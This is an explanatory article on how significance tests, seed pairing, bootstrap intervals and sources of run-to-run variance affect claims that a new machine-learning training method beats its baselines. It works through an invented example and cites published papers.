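# Significance tests for new training algorithms: comparing a method with its baselines across many datasets and metrics

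## What does a table of significance marks claim?

A training algorithm sets the adjustable numbers, or parameters, of a machine-learning model from examples. Researchers who propose a new one usually compare it with baselines, the existing methods it should improve on. They train a model with each method on several datasets, score the results with one or more metrics such as accuracy, and print the scores in a table. Many add a mark (a star, a plus sign, bold type) wherever a statistical test found a difference between the new method and a baseline. How well a count of these marks supports the claim that the new method is better depends on what each test compared and on what "better" means.

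The tests exist because training is partly random. A typical algorithm starts from random parameter values and goes through the examples in random order, so training twice on the same data gives slightly different models and different scores. The computer generates these random choices from a number called the random seed. A run is one complete training and evaluation of a model, usually with its own seed. A single run may score well by luck, so authors repeat each method a few times and compare averages. A cell is one comparison of the new method with one baseline on one dataset and one metric.

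In a hypothetical example, a research group compares a new training method with four baselines on six datasets. The group trains each of the five methods five times on every dataset, for a total of 150 runs, and scores each run for worst-group accuracy and average accuracy. It then tests the new method against each baseline on each dataset and metric. This gives 4 × 6 × 2 = 48 cells, each with a test of five scores against five. The cells share data because the new method's five worst-group scores on a dataset enter four cells, one per baseline. A lucky set of runs therefore helps the new method in all four.

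### Why there are two metrics

Average accuracy is the share of all test examples that a model classifies correctly. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any predefined group of test examples. Papers on robustness commonly report both. For instance, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses these two metrics with four image datasets and two text datasets, the same layout as the invented example.

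This is because a model can have high average accuracy and still fail on most examples from one group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured this gap on Waterbirds, a dataset they built by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, mostly water for waterbirds and mostly land for landbirds. A model can do well on such data by using the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training examples show a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, a model reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set and 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits in which the task was to classify hair colour, the two figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

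Worst-group accuracy alone would be just as incomplete, since a method can raise it while lowering the average. Sagawa and colleagues also tried group DRO, which minimises the error on the worst group instead of the average error, together with a strong penalty that keeps the model from fitting its training data perfectly. On CelebA, group DRO reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group, against 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty, but its average accuracy was lower, at 93.5% against 95.8%. A table of significance marks could therefore mark group DRO as better on worst-group accuracy and worse on average accuracy.

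### What a single mark means

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, which for a cell is that the two methods would have the same average score over an unlimited number of runs. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose that in one cell of the invented example the new method averages 84% over its five runs, the baseline averages 81%, and the test gives p = 0.03. If the null hypothesis were true, about 3% of repetitions of the comparison would show a gap at least this large relative to the spread between runs, in either direction.

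By convention, authors mark a cell when its p-value is below 0.05. They call this threshold "the 5% level", "95% confidence" or, occasionally, "confidence 0.05".

A false positive is a marked cell in which the methods are equal. If the test's assumptions hold, a threshold of 0.05 produces false positives in 5% of the cells where the methods are equal. A false negative is an unmarked cell in which the methods differ. Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a stated size. A test with 80% power for a difference of three points misses one in five differences of that size. Authors choose the threshold, and the power then depends on the size of the difference, the spread between runs and the number of runs.

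An unmarked cell is poor evidence that two methods are equal. In *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (2026), for example, the proposed training method, PolyStep, beat the best competing method on all five seeds in each of six comparisons, by average margins of 2.3 to 13.4 percentage points. All six tests still gave p = 0.0625, the lowest value the chosen test can produce with five pairs of runs.

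The phrase "95% confidence" invites a different mistake, which is to read a mark as a 95% probability that the new method is better. The calculation of a p-value assumes that the methods are equal, so the result cannot also be the probability that they are. The 95% refers to cells without a true difference: the test leaves 95% of those unmarked. The share of marked cells that hold a true difference is another quantity. If π is the share of all cells with a true difference, w the power and α the threshold, it equals

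$$\frac{\pi w}{\pi w + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

If 20 of a table's 100 cells hold a true difference, a test with 50% power and a 5% threshold marks on average 10 of those 20 and 4 of the other 80, so 71% of the marks are right. If only 5 cells hold a true difference, the share drops to 34%, although the threshold and the label "95% confidence" are the same. To work out the probability that a marked method is better, a reader also needs an estimate of how often new methods differ from their baselines, which the table does not contain.

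A significance mark also doesn't show the size of the difference, which a confidence interval estimates. If an experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% confidence intervals would contain the true difference. When the interval excludes zero, the matching test gives a p-value below 0.05. *GRIT* (2025), a paper on a robust training method of that name, includes such intervals over ten seeds. In one comparison, GRIT led another method by 1.3 points of worst-group accuracy, with an interval from −0.5 to 3.0. That cell would be blank in a table of marks, though the data are compatible with a lead of three points as well as with none. One version of GRIT led ordinary training by 47.2 points, with an interval from 42.6 to 51.9. A table of marks would give this lead the same star as a much smaller significant one.

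### Marks in published papers

In *Optimization of distributions differences for classification*, Bonyadi, Tieng and Reutens (2017) compared three variants of a new classifier, ODD, with six established classifiers. For each of eleven datasets, they drew fifty random training sets, trained every method on each one and tested it on the remaining examples. Their table gives the average score of each established classifier, followed by one symbol for each variant of ODD. An asterisk means that a t-test, a standard test for a difference between averages, found the established classifier worse than that variant. A plus sign means that the established classifier was better, and a minus sign means that there was no significant difference.

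On a breast cancer dataset, for example, the naive Bayes classifier has a test score of 96.37, marked with an asterisk, a minus sign and another asterisk. The asterisks mean that it did significantly worse than two variants of the new method, which both scored 97.06. The minus sign means that it did not differ significantly from a third variant, which scored 96.6. Because the marks are on the baselines' scores, asterisks favour the new method. Bonyadi and colleagues define the minus sign as "the same", but a non-significant result does not show that two methods perform equally well. The table has 198 of these marks for test performance alone. Two naive Bayes entries have three asterisks each, although they list "N/A" instead of a score.

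*Optirank* (Malsot, Martins and colleagues, 2023) compares five classifiers on eleven tasks that use measurements of gene activity, such as identifying the organ in which a tumour began. In its main table, bold type instead marks every classifier that did not score significantly worse than the best one on that task, so several can be bold in one row. An appendix reports paired t-tests, which work on the differences between matched scores, for every pair of classifiers on every task, making 110 tests in total. In the appendix, a minus sign means significantly worse, and a blank means no significant difference.

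The paper's most important comparison is between optirank, which learns a subset of genes against which to rank the others, and rank-lr, which ranks each gene against all genes. Malsot and colleagues write that the two differed significantly on only one task, in favour of optirank. Their appendix shows a second significant difference, in favour of rank-lr, on a task called TMfacs-MWS. They conclude that the two classifiers perform about equally well overall.

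*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a recent paper on language models, reports the p-values themselves. It starts from GRPO, an algorithm that has a model write several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When the answers are all right or all wrong, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from the question. The paper's method, AVSPO, adds artificial reward values to the average in such groups so that the model keeps learning. The significance table has eight cells, one for each combination of four models and two mathematics benchmarks, and compares AVSPO only with GRPO, using five seeds per method. AVSPO's average gains range from 5.6 to 9.6 percentage points and the p-values from 0.001 to 0.012, so every cell passes the threshold.

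He and colleagues report their main results in a larger table, covering six models and seven benchmarks, and describe them as single-run results. But all sixteen scores that also appear in the significance table match the five-seed averages there to the decimal. Single runs would rarely if ever match averages that closely, so it is unclear whether the main table reports single runs or averages.

The same format also appears in work on optimizers, the part of a training algorithm that updates the parameters. *OptiRoulette Optimizer* (2026) reports a separate paired t-test for each dataset and metric, over ten matched seeds. Readers always need to check the symbols against the caption, because some symbols don't refer to tests. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with eight baselines on five datasets, and its asterisks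 mark numbers copied from earlier papers.

### Four claims that one table can suggest

The narrowest reading of a mark is that the new method is *better in this cell*, meaning that on this dataset and metric, its average over many runs would exceed this baseline's. A single test addresses this claim, and the choice of baseline is part of it. In the significance table of He and colleagues, the largest model scores 77.4% on the benchmark GSM8K after training with AVSPO and 71.8% after GRPO, with p = 0.004. The main table gives 89.2% for the same model before either kind of training, under the better of two prompts. The p-value applies only to the comparison with GRPO, not to the comparison with the model before this training.

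The claim that the method is *better somewhere* means that at least one of the 48 cells holds a true difference in its favour. A single mark is weak evidence for this claim, because the chance that at least one cell gets a mark by luck grows with the number of cells.

*Better everywhere* requires a true difference in all 48 cells. A table with 30 marks and 18 blanks doesn't settle whether this holds, since any of the blanks may be a false negative. The claim also can't extend beyond the comparisons that were tested. He and colleagues write that their five-seed experiments confirm significance for all of AVSPO's improvements, but the tests cover only 8 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, and one of the four rival training methods. Robustness researchers often want to show only that a method is better on the worst group and no worse on average. Blank cells in the average-accuracy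 columns do not show that it is no worse.

The broadest claim is that the method is *better in general* on datasets of this kind, including untried ones. For this claim, the datasets are the sample, so more runs on the same six cannot replace a seventh dataset. *IG-Search* (2026), on training language models to use search, comes closer to testing this claim with one paired t-test across seven benchmarks (p < 0.01). *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) also relies on one overall test. Average accuracy over its benchmarks rose from 36.1% to 37.3% (p ≈ 0.008), and the paper treats the gains on two small competition benchmarks as only directional. But the observations in that test are five seeds rather than the benchmarks, so it supports a claim about the average over these benchmarks and provides little evidence about others.

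A method can be better in general and still lose in some cells, so authors often summarise a table by counting. Bonyadi and colleagues count the datasets on which ODD did significantly better than a rival and subtract those on which it did significantly worse. For one variant, all six totals on test data are positive, and they conclude that this variant was significantly better than every rival on a majority of datasets. Against the multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network, the total is +1. The detailed table shows that ODD did significantly better on four of the eleven datasets and significantly worse on three, with no significant difference on the other four.

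## How is a single cell tested?

In the invented example, the claim that the new method is better in one cell rests on ten scores. Suppose that the cell for average accuracy on one of the six datasets holds these scores, in percent:

| Seed | New method | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1 | 83.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 84.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 84.2 | 84.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 86.9 | 85.2 | 1.7 |
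| 5 | 85.3 | 83.1 | 2.2 |
| Average | 85.5 | 84.0 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The new method leads by 1.5 points. For such data, authors usually choose one of four tests or compute a bootstrap interval, and here the choice decides whether the cell gets a mark:

| Method | Treats runs with the same seed as pairs | Result | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | no | p = 0.042 | yes |
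| Mann-Whitney test | no | p = 0.056 | no |
| Paired t-test | yes | p = 0.017 | yes |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | yes | p = 0.0625 | no |
| Bootstrap 95% interval | no | about 0.4 to 2.6 points | yes |

The p-values are two-sided, meaning that they count differences in either direction.

### Welch's t-test

A t-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, an estimate of how much that difference would vary if the researchers repeated all the runs. In Welch's version, the result is

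$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1^2}{N_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{N_2}}},$$

where $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$ the standard deviations and $N_1$ and $N_2$ the numbers of runs. In the example, the standard error is √(1.025/5 + 0.905/5) = 0.6213 points, so t = 2.41.

If the two methods had the same true average, t would vary around zero and follow a bell-shaped curve, the t-distribution. This curve has heavier tails than the normal distribution, because $s_1$ and $s_2$ are themselves estimates from a few runs. How heavy they are depends on a number called the degrees of freedom:

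$$\nu \approx \frac{\left(\dfrac{s_1^2}{N_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{N_2}\right)^2}{\dfrac{s_1^4}{N_1^2(N_1-1)} + \dfrac{s_2^4}{N_2^2(N_2-1)}}.$$

Here ν is 7.97. A t distribution with that many degrees of freedom has 4.2% of its area beyond ±2.41, so p = 0.042. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.07 to 2.93 points, which barely excludes zero.

The test assumes that the runs are independent and that the scores are roughly normally distributed. Unlike the older Student's t-test, it does not assume that both methods have the same spread. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, checked how much such assumptions matter. They drew scores for two equally good methods from distributions of various shapes, applied six tests and counted the false positives. The two t-tests were the most robust, and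 Welch's had slightly fewer false positives than Student's. But when at least one distribution was skewed, the false positive rate could reach about 10% instead of 5%, even with many runs. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test with a stricter threshold, such as 0.01, when the shape of the distributions is in doubt. All four p-values in the example are above 0.01.

### The Mann-Whitney test

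The Mann-Whitney test, also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, uses only the order of the scores. It compares each of the new method's five runs with each of the baseline's five runs, and its statistic, U, is the number of these 25 comparisons that the new method wins. In the example, the runs that scored 86.0, 86.9 and 85.3 each beat all five baseline runs, the one that scored 85.1 beats four, and the one that scored 84.2 beats three, so U is 22.

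If both methods produced scores from the same distribution, each of the 252 ways to choose the new method's five ranks from the ten would be equally likely. Seven of them give a U of 22 or more, and another seven give 3 or less, which is as extreme in the other direction. The p-value is therefore 14/252 = 0.056. Because U is a whole number, p changes in steps. If the new method's weakest run had scored 84.7 instead of 84.2, U would be 23 and p would be 0.032.

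The test does not require normally distributed scores, and a failed run simply gets the lowest rank, however bad its score. *From Digital to Physical Reservoir Computing* (2026), a paper on soft robots used as computing devices, gives this as one reason for choosing the test, since some of the runs had diverged.

*t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* explains that Mann-Whitney is a test of medians only if the two distributions differ in location alone, though textbooks often describe it as one without that condition. Otherwise, the null hypothesis is that a random run of one method has a 50% chance of beating a random run of the other. A difference in spread can then produce a small p-value even if the means and medians are equal. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, the test's false positive rate exceeded 10% at every sample size when both distributions had two peaks and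 the same median, but one was twice as wide. Scores could look like this if both methods sometimes fail and the gap between success and failure is larger for one of them.

### Tests on pairs of runs

Neither of these tests uses the seed column of the table. If two runs with the same seed have something in common, such as the same training examples, researchers can compare them directly. The paired t-test uses only the differences within pairs:

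$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, $s_d$ the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of pairs. It has n − 1 degrees of freedom and assumes that the differences are independent and roughly normal. In the example, the standard error falls to 0.38 points, t rises to 3.97, and p is 0.017.

The p-value is lower than Welch's because both methods tended to do well on the same seeds. For two scores X and Y from the same seed,

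$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

The covariance is positive when the scores rise and fall together. In the example, their correlation is 0.63, and the variance of the differences is 0.715 instead of the 1.93 expected for unrelated scores.

However, with five runs per method, pairing leaves the test four degrees of freedom instead of about eight, so t must exceed 2.78 instead of 2.31 for a difference to be marked significant. When the two methods' scores have equal spreads, a paired interval is narrower than Welch's only if the correlation between paired scores exceeds roughly 0.3.

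The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the negative ones to give a statistic called W. In the example, the difference of 0.1 has rank 1 and the difference of 2.2 has rank 5. None is negative, so W is 0. Under the null hypothesis, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so the five differences have 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns of signs. Two of these patterns, all positive and all negative, are as extreme as the observed one, so p = 2/32 = 0.0625.

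*Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) applies the same enumeration to seven seeds, which have 128 sign patterns. As is conventional, the paper drops differences of exactly zero and gives differences of equal size the average of their ranks. Dropping a zero loses information. If two of the five pairs in a cell had equal scores, only three differences would remain, and p could not fall below 0.25. Researchers also use this test with datasets in place of seeds, which tests a different claim.

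### The smallest p-values that rank tests can reach

A rank test gives its lowest p-value when the outcome is as one-sided as possible. For Mann-Whitney, this happens when every run of one method beats every run of the other. With n runs per method, there are $\binom{2n}{n}$ ways to assign the ranks, and two of them are this extreme, one in each direction. For the signed-rank test, the extreme outcome is that all n differences have the same sign, which is true of two patterns out of $2^n$. The smallest two-sided p-values are therefore

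$$p_{\text{Mann-Whitney}} = \frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}, \qquad p_{\text{signed-rank}} = \frac{2}{2^n}.$$

| Runs per method | Mann-Whitney | Signed-rank |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0079 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.0022 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.0020 |

With three runs per method, neither test can give a significant result at the 5% level, however large the difference. In simulations by Colas and colleagues with three runs, the Mann-Whitney test never detected a difference of two standard deviations, whereas Welch's test detected it 37% of the time.

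*Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* states that a Mann-Whitney p-value always exceeds 0.05 with seven or fewer observations in total. This is true of two-sided tests, where comparing three runs with four gives a p-value of at least 2/35 = 0.057. A one-sided test, which counts only differences in favour of the new method, halves the minimum. *From Digital to Physical Reservoir Computing* uses one-sided tests with four runs per method, so the minimum is 1/70 = 0.014. Many of its significant results have exactly this value, which occurs whenever every run of the new method beats every run of the baseline, by whatever margin.

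The signed-rank test needs at least six pairs to mark a difference as significant, and with six, all the differences must have the same sign. PolyStep, the training method from the previous section, won on all five seeds but had p = 0.0625 in every comparison, because that is the lowest p-value possible with five pairs. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) omits significance tests from a five-seed experiment for the same reason. In its main comparison, which used ten seeds, the new system beat most baselines on every seed, so the p-values for those baselines equal the minimum of 0.002. The paper notes that the number of seeds on which the system was ahead is arguably more informative than the p-value.

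These limits conflict with common advice. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls the signed-rank test the default replacement for the paired t-test when normality is not assured. *GraphNetz* (2026), which presents a tool for benchmarking neural networks on graphs, recommends the signed-rank test as the default for small samples, while acknowledging that it would lack power with five seeds. In that paper, the same 10 of 18 comparisons were significant under both tests with ten seeds, but none would have been significant under the signed-rank test with five.

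The paired t-test can give much lower p-values with five pairs because it assumes the differences are normally distributed, which lets it use their sizes as well as their signs. Five differences are too few to check this assumption, but a p-value of 0.001 from a paired t-test on five seeds depends partly on it.

A test with a low minimum p-value can still miss real differences. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) estimates that, in its noisiest setting, its Mann-Whitney test with five seeds had a power of only 0.33 when a baseline's worst-case error was 1.5 times as large as the new method's.

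### When does a shared seed make a pair?

A seed is only the starting point for a sequence of random numbers. Runs of two methods with the same seed form a meaningful pair if the seed gives them something in common that affects their scores. In *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition*, the seed determines the training examples and their order, so methods run with the same seed learn from the same sequence. An unhelpful sequence is likely to lower all their scores.

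*Merged amplitude encoding for Chebyshev quantum Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (Wakaura, 2026) provides a counterexample. It compares an original and a merged circuit for a simulated quantum model, using signed-rank tests on runs paired by seed. For each of the 16 seeds, the program trained the original circuit first, then took the merged circuit's starting parameters from later in the same random sequence. As Wakaura acknowledges, the paired runs therefore shared neither starting parameters nor simulated measurement noise. Since all seeds used the same training data, the paired runs were no more alike than two runs with different seeds. The runs were truly paired in another of the paper's comparisons, where the merged circuit started from the trained parameters of the original circuit with the same seed.

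The problem can arise whenever one method uses more random numbers than the other, because every later draw then differs. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) shows the effect in simulations of births and maternal deaths with and without a medical intervention. Results with the same seed were correlated even when each simulation drew all its numbers from one central generator, but the correlation was stronger when the software matched the individual draws.

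For training algorithms, a partial remedy is to give each source of randomness its own seed. Two methods can then have the same initial parameters and example order even if only one of them uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) used separate seeds to measure the effects of data sampling, random changes to training examples, initial parameters, example order and dropout separately.

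Pairing can save many runs when the paired outcomes are strongly correlated. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) simulated an economy with and without a basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. The correlations between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one setting, the estimated effect on the Gini index of wealth, a measure of inequality, was −0.039. The 95% interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and from −0.097 to 0.018 without it. If the two sets of outcomes have equal variance and correlation ρ, pairing gives about the same precision as 1/(1 − ρ) times as many unpaired runs, or ten times as many when ρ is 0.9.

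But the systems that Sharma compared used the same learning algorithm and differed only in one policy instrument. Sharma cautions that pairing may help less if two algorithms use the seed for different random processes, and that it is harmful if the correlation is negative.

Bhardwaj, Vock and Steckhan (2026), in *Train, Test, Re-evaluate*, relied on pairing for methods that differed more. They trained a hand detector either on real photographs or in two stages, first on real and synthetic images together and then on real ones. They used paired t-tests on three matched seeds, reasoning that the noise from a shared seed cancels out in the difference. However, the first stage of the two-stage method used twice as many images, so the two methods could not have seen the same sequence of examples. Pairing seems to have cancelled little noise, since the reported effect size implies that the differences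 had a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, compared with 3.6 for the baseline's own scores. The two-stage method led by 8.7 points, but even this large gain missed the 5% threshold (p = 0.071).

Researchers can't tell from the scores whether a pairing is meaningful. With five pairs of unrelated scores, a correlation of 0.63 or stronger, positive or negative, appears about a quarter of the time. Yet pairing strongly affects the result. For the ten scores in the example, the paired t-test gives p = 0.0006 if both methods' runs are paired in order from best to worst, and p = 0.16 if one method's order is reversed. Researchers therefore need to decide on pairing before they see the scores, based on what their code does with the seed. If the seed gives the runs nothing in common, Welch's test is the better choice. Colas and colleagues treat runs of different reinforcement learning algorithms,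 which learn by trial and error from rewards, as unpaired.

### The bootstrap interval

The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a difference by resampling the observed scores. For the example, a computer draws five scores at random from the new method's five, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for the baseline and records the difference between the two averages. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences form the percentile interval, the simplest type of bootstrap interval. A cell gets a mark if the interval excludes zero. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, recommends at least 10,000 repetitions for routine use.

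The method needs no formula for the distribution of scores, but it needs enough runs to represent that distribution. With five runs, the percentile interval is too narrow for two reasons. Resampling gives a standard error only √(4/5) ≈ 0.89 times the usual estimate, and the interval, unlike one based on the t-distribution, doesn't allow for uncertainty in the estimated spread. Hesterberg calculates that, for the average of a single group of five normally distributed values, these two effects together make each end of the interval miss the true average 7.7% of the time instead of 2.5%. A "95%" interval therefore contains the true average only about 85% of the time. More resampling cannot correct this, because it adds no new runs. In the example, the percentile interval is about 0.4 to 2.6 points, narrower than the 0.07 to 2.93 from Welch's test.

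Hesterberg says that people often choose the bootstrap for small samples and classical methods for large ones, and considers this backward. One correction for small samples is to use more extreme percentiles. With five values, the corrected interval runs from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile instead of from the 2.5th to the 97.5th, but Hesterberg finds that it still performs poorly.

### A significant difference between identical algorithms

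*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives an example of a false positive by comparing a reinforcement learning algorithm, DDPG, with itself. "Algo1" and "Algo2" were each five runs of the same code, with different seeds, learning to control a simulated running robot. Algo1 appeared to be clearly better. Welch's test gave p = 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference in reward ran from 259 to 1,564.

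A single case like this is not evidence that the test is faulty, since a threshold of 0.05 should produce a false positive in one of twenty such comparisons. Colas and colleagues therefore also measured the false positive rate. They took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them and tested for a difference. Because both groups came from the same algorithm, every significant result was a false positive. With five runs per group, the rate was slightly above 5% for Welch's test and around 10% for the bootstrap. The exact figures are for one algorithm on one task, but the bootstrap's excess is expected from Hesterberg's calculation. Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs.

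Another comparison in the same paper shows the opposite risk, which is missing a true difference. Two versions of DDPG that explored differently had average rewards of 3,523 and 4,905 over five runs. Welch's test found no significant difference (p = 0.10), but the bootstrap interval excluded zero. With ten runs per version, both tests found a significant difference (p = 0.0037 for Welch's). The bootstrap was right with five runs, but a test that marks cells as significant too readily will also detect true differences more often.

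### A stricter protocol for small gains

Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposed a protocol for papers that report gains of one or two points from only a few runs. It starts by training the baseline and the new variant with the same seeds, which control the initial parameters, the order of the data and any random changes to the examples. The variant counts as significantly better only if the paired differences pass two tests:

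- The 95% bootstrap interval for their average must lie entirely above zero. Du uses the BCa interval, which adjusts the percentiles for bias and skewness.
- A sign-flip test must give p < 0.05. This test reverses the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. It resembles the signed-rank test but uses the differences themselves instead of their ranks.

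Du tried the protocol with three seeds on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and a version with labelling errors called CIFAR-10N, and on the news dataset AG News. The variants used common techniques such as label smoothing, which makes the training labels less absolute. The gains and intervals are in percentage points:

| Dataset and change | Average gain | BCa interval | Sign-flip p | Welch p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
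| CIFAR-10, label smoothing | 1.82 | 0.37 to 2.62 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing and stronger augmentation | 0.93 | 0.32 to 1.47 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10N, label smoothing | 1.02 | −1.26 to 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10N, smoothing and stronger augmentation | 0.93 | 0.35 to 1.41 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| AG News, label smoothing | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| AG News, smoothing and word dropout | 1.03 | 0.76 to 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.003 |

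Two of the six gains were significant under Welch's test and none were under the protocol. Du regards the two significant results as overconfident and the protocol's caution as a safeguard. But the true gains are unknown, so the two results may well be correct. Du also checked for false positives on CIFAR-10 and AG News by comparing the baseline with an identical copy of itself. Because both copies used the same seeds, every difference was exactly zero, and any test would have passed. Colas and colleagues ran their identical algorithms with different seeds, which made their comparison informative.

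With three seeds, the protocol also could not have found a significant difference. Three differences have only eight sign patterns, so the sign-flip p-value cannot fall below 0.25, except through small random sampling errors, which explain the values of 0.24. Even a gain of 20 points would not have been significant. Du writes that the protocol can detect moderate effects with five or more seeds, but with five the minimum p-value is still 0.0625. A positive result requires at least six seeds, and with six the variant must win on every one.

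With three seeds, the bootstrap condition is too easy to meet, while the protocol's other condition is impossible to meet. Every resampled average lies between the smallest and largest observed differences, so the bootstrap interval excludes zero whenever all three differences are positive. For two equally good methods, this happens by chance in about one comparison out of eight.

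## What do repeated runs measure, and what do they leave out?

All the tests described so far estimate noise from the spread between runs. Anything that stays the same in every run of a method adds nothing to that spread, even if it raised or lowered the method's average. In the invented example, the research group changes only the seed between runs, so all 25 runs on a dataset use the same training set and test set. The five runs of a method also share their hyperparameters, which are settings the group chooses before training, such as the learning rate (the size of each update to the parameters). The p-values therefore apply to repeating the experiment with new seeds and everything else unchanged.

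### Sources of variation

At least seven things can change a score without any change in the method:

| Source | What varies | Varies between runs in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | the parameter values at the start of training | yes |
| Data order | the sequence of training examples | yes |
| Augmentation and dropout | random changes to the examples or the network during training | yes |
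| Numerical noise | rounding errors, which depend on hardware and software | yes |
| Training sample | which examples happen to be in the training set | no |
| Test sample | which examples happen to be in the test set | no |
| Hyperparameter search | which settings the search happens to select | no |

The best-known measurements come from Bouthillier and colleagues, who in 2021 varied one source of variation at a time on five tasks. Two were image tasks, two were language tasks for the model BERT, and one was predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source of randomness within training, they trained 200 times, changing only that source's seed. To vary the data, they drew new training sets from the dataset with replacement and tested each model on the examples left out. They also repeated the hyperparameter search 20 times with each of three common search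 methods, allowing up to 200 trials per search.

Resampling the data produced the most variance. Initialisation generally produced less than half as much, which was about the same as data order. Repeating the hyperparameter search produced about as much as initialisation on average. The separate variances do not sum to the total because the sources are not independent.

Much of the data effect seems to come from the limited number of test examples. If a model classifies each example correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its accuracy on m examples has a standard deviation of

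$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

For a model with 85% accuracy and 1,000 test examples, the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points in measured accuracy. On the three classification tasks where Bouthillier and colleagues checked the formula, its estimates were close to the standard deviations they observed when resampling the data.

Numerical noise was hard to remove. On the image segmentation task, runs with identical seeds still gave different results, so the researchers trained 200 such runs to measure the variation they could not control. Changing the GPU model or PyTorch version also changed the results. A paper that copies a baseline's score from an earlier publication may therefore be comparing methods run on different hardware or software, and rerunning its own method with different seeds would not reveal the effect of that difference.

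These proportions don't carry over to every method. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, studied networks that predict a number together with its uncertainty. They trained each method on 50 fresh training sets at each of nine sizes, from 10 to 2,000 examples, and kept the test set fixed. For two of the methods, the variance between runs peaked at intermediate training set sizes on several of the six datasets. At the peak on the Seoul Bike dataset, a single run of one method had a 5.9% chance of landing within 10% of the average over all runs. For two other methods, the variance usually declined smoothly as the training set grew. Each repetition used both a new training set and new random choices, so the experiment measures only their combined effect.

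### Why more seeds do not remove the noise from tuning

Suppose that a group searches for hyperparameters once and then trains the method k times with the result. If the search happened to find unusually good settings, all k scores are higher than they would typically be. Let v be the variance of a single score over everything random, including the search, and let ρ be the correlation between two scores that share a search. The variance of the average is the sum of all variances and covariances, divided by k². There are k variances of size v and k(k − 1) covariances of size ρv, so

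$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{kv + k(k-1)\rho v}{k^2} = \frac{v}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho v.$$

This formula comes from Bouthillier and colleagues, who apply it to any source of variation that the runs share. If every run had its own search, ρ would be zero and the variance would be v/k. With a shared search, the first term shrinks as k grows but the second approaches ρv, so adding seeds cannot bring the variance below ρv.

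The usual standard error, s/√k, misses the second term. The observed standard deviation s reflects only the differences between runs, and a shared search creates none. Suppose that, for each of two methods, seeds contribute a standard deviation of 1.0 point and the search 0.7 points. Then v is 1.49 and ρ is 0.33. Suppose also that the scores are normally distributed and that the methods would be equally good on average over many searches. If a group tunes each method once, the difference between their averages behaves as follows:

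| Runs per method | Standard error estimated from the seeds | True standard error | Cells marked at the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 1.17 | 25% |
| 20 | 0.32 | 1.04 | 54% |
| 50 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 70% |

More runs make the problem worse, because with 50 runs the test reliably detects that one search found slightly better settings than the other. The significance mark then looks like evidence about the methods.

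Bouthillier and colleagues also compared up to 100 runs after a single search with the ideal procedure, in which every run has its own search. When only the initialisation varied, averaging many runs was only about as precise as averaging two ideal runs, even on the most favourable task. When everything except the search varied, the average was as precise as that of 2 to 100 ideal runs, depending on the task. For 100 runs, the ideal procedure took 1,070 hours and the single-search procedure took 21.

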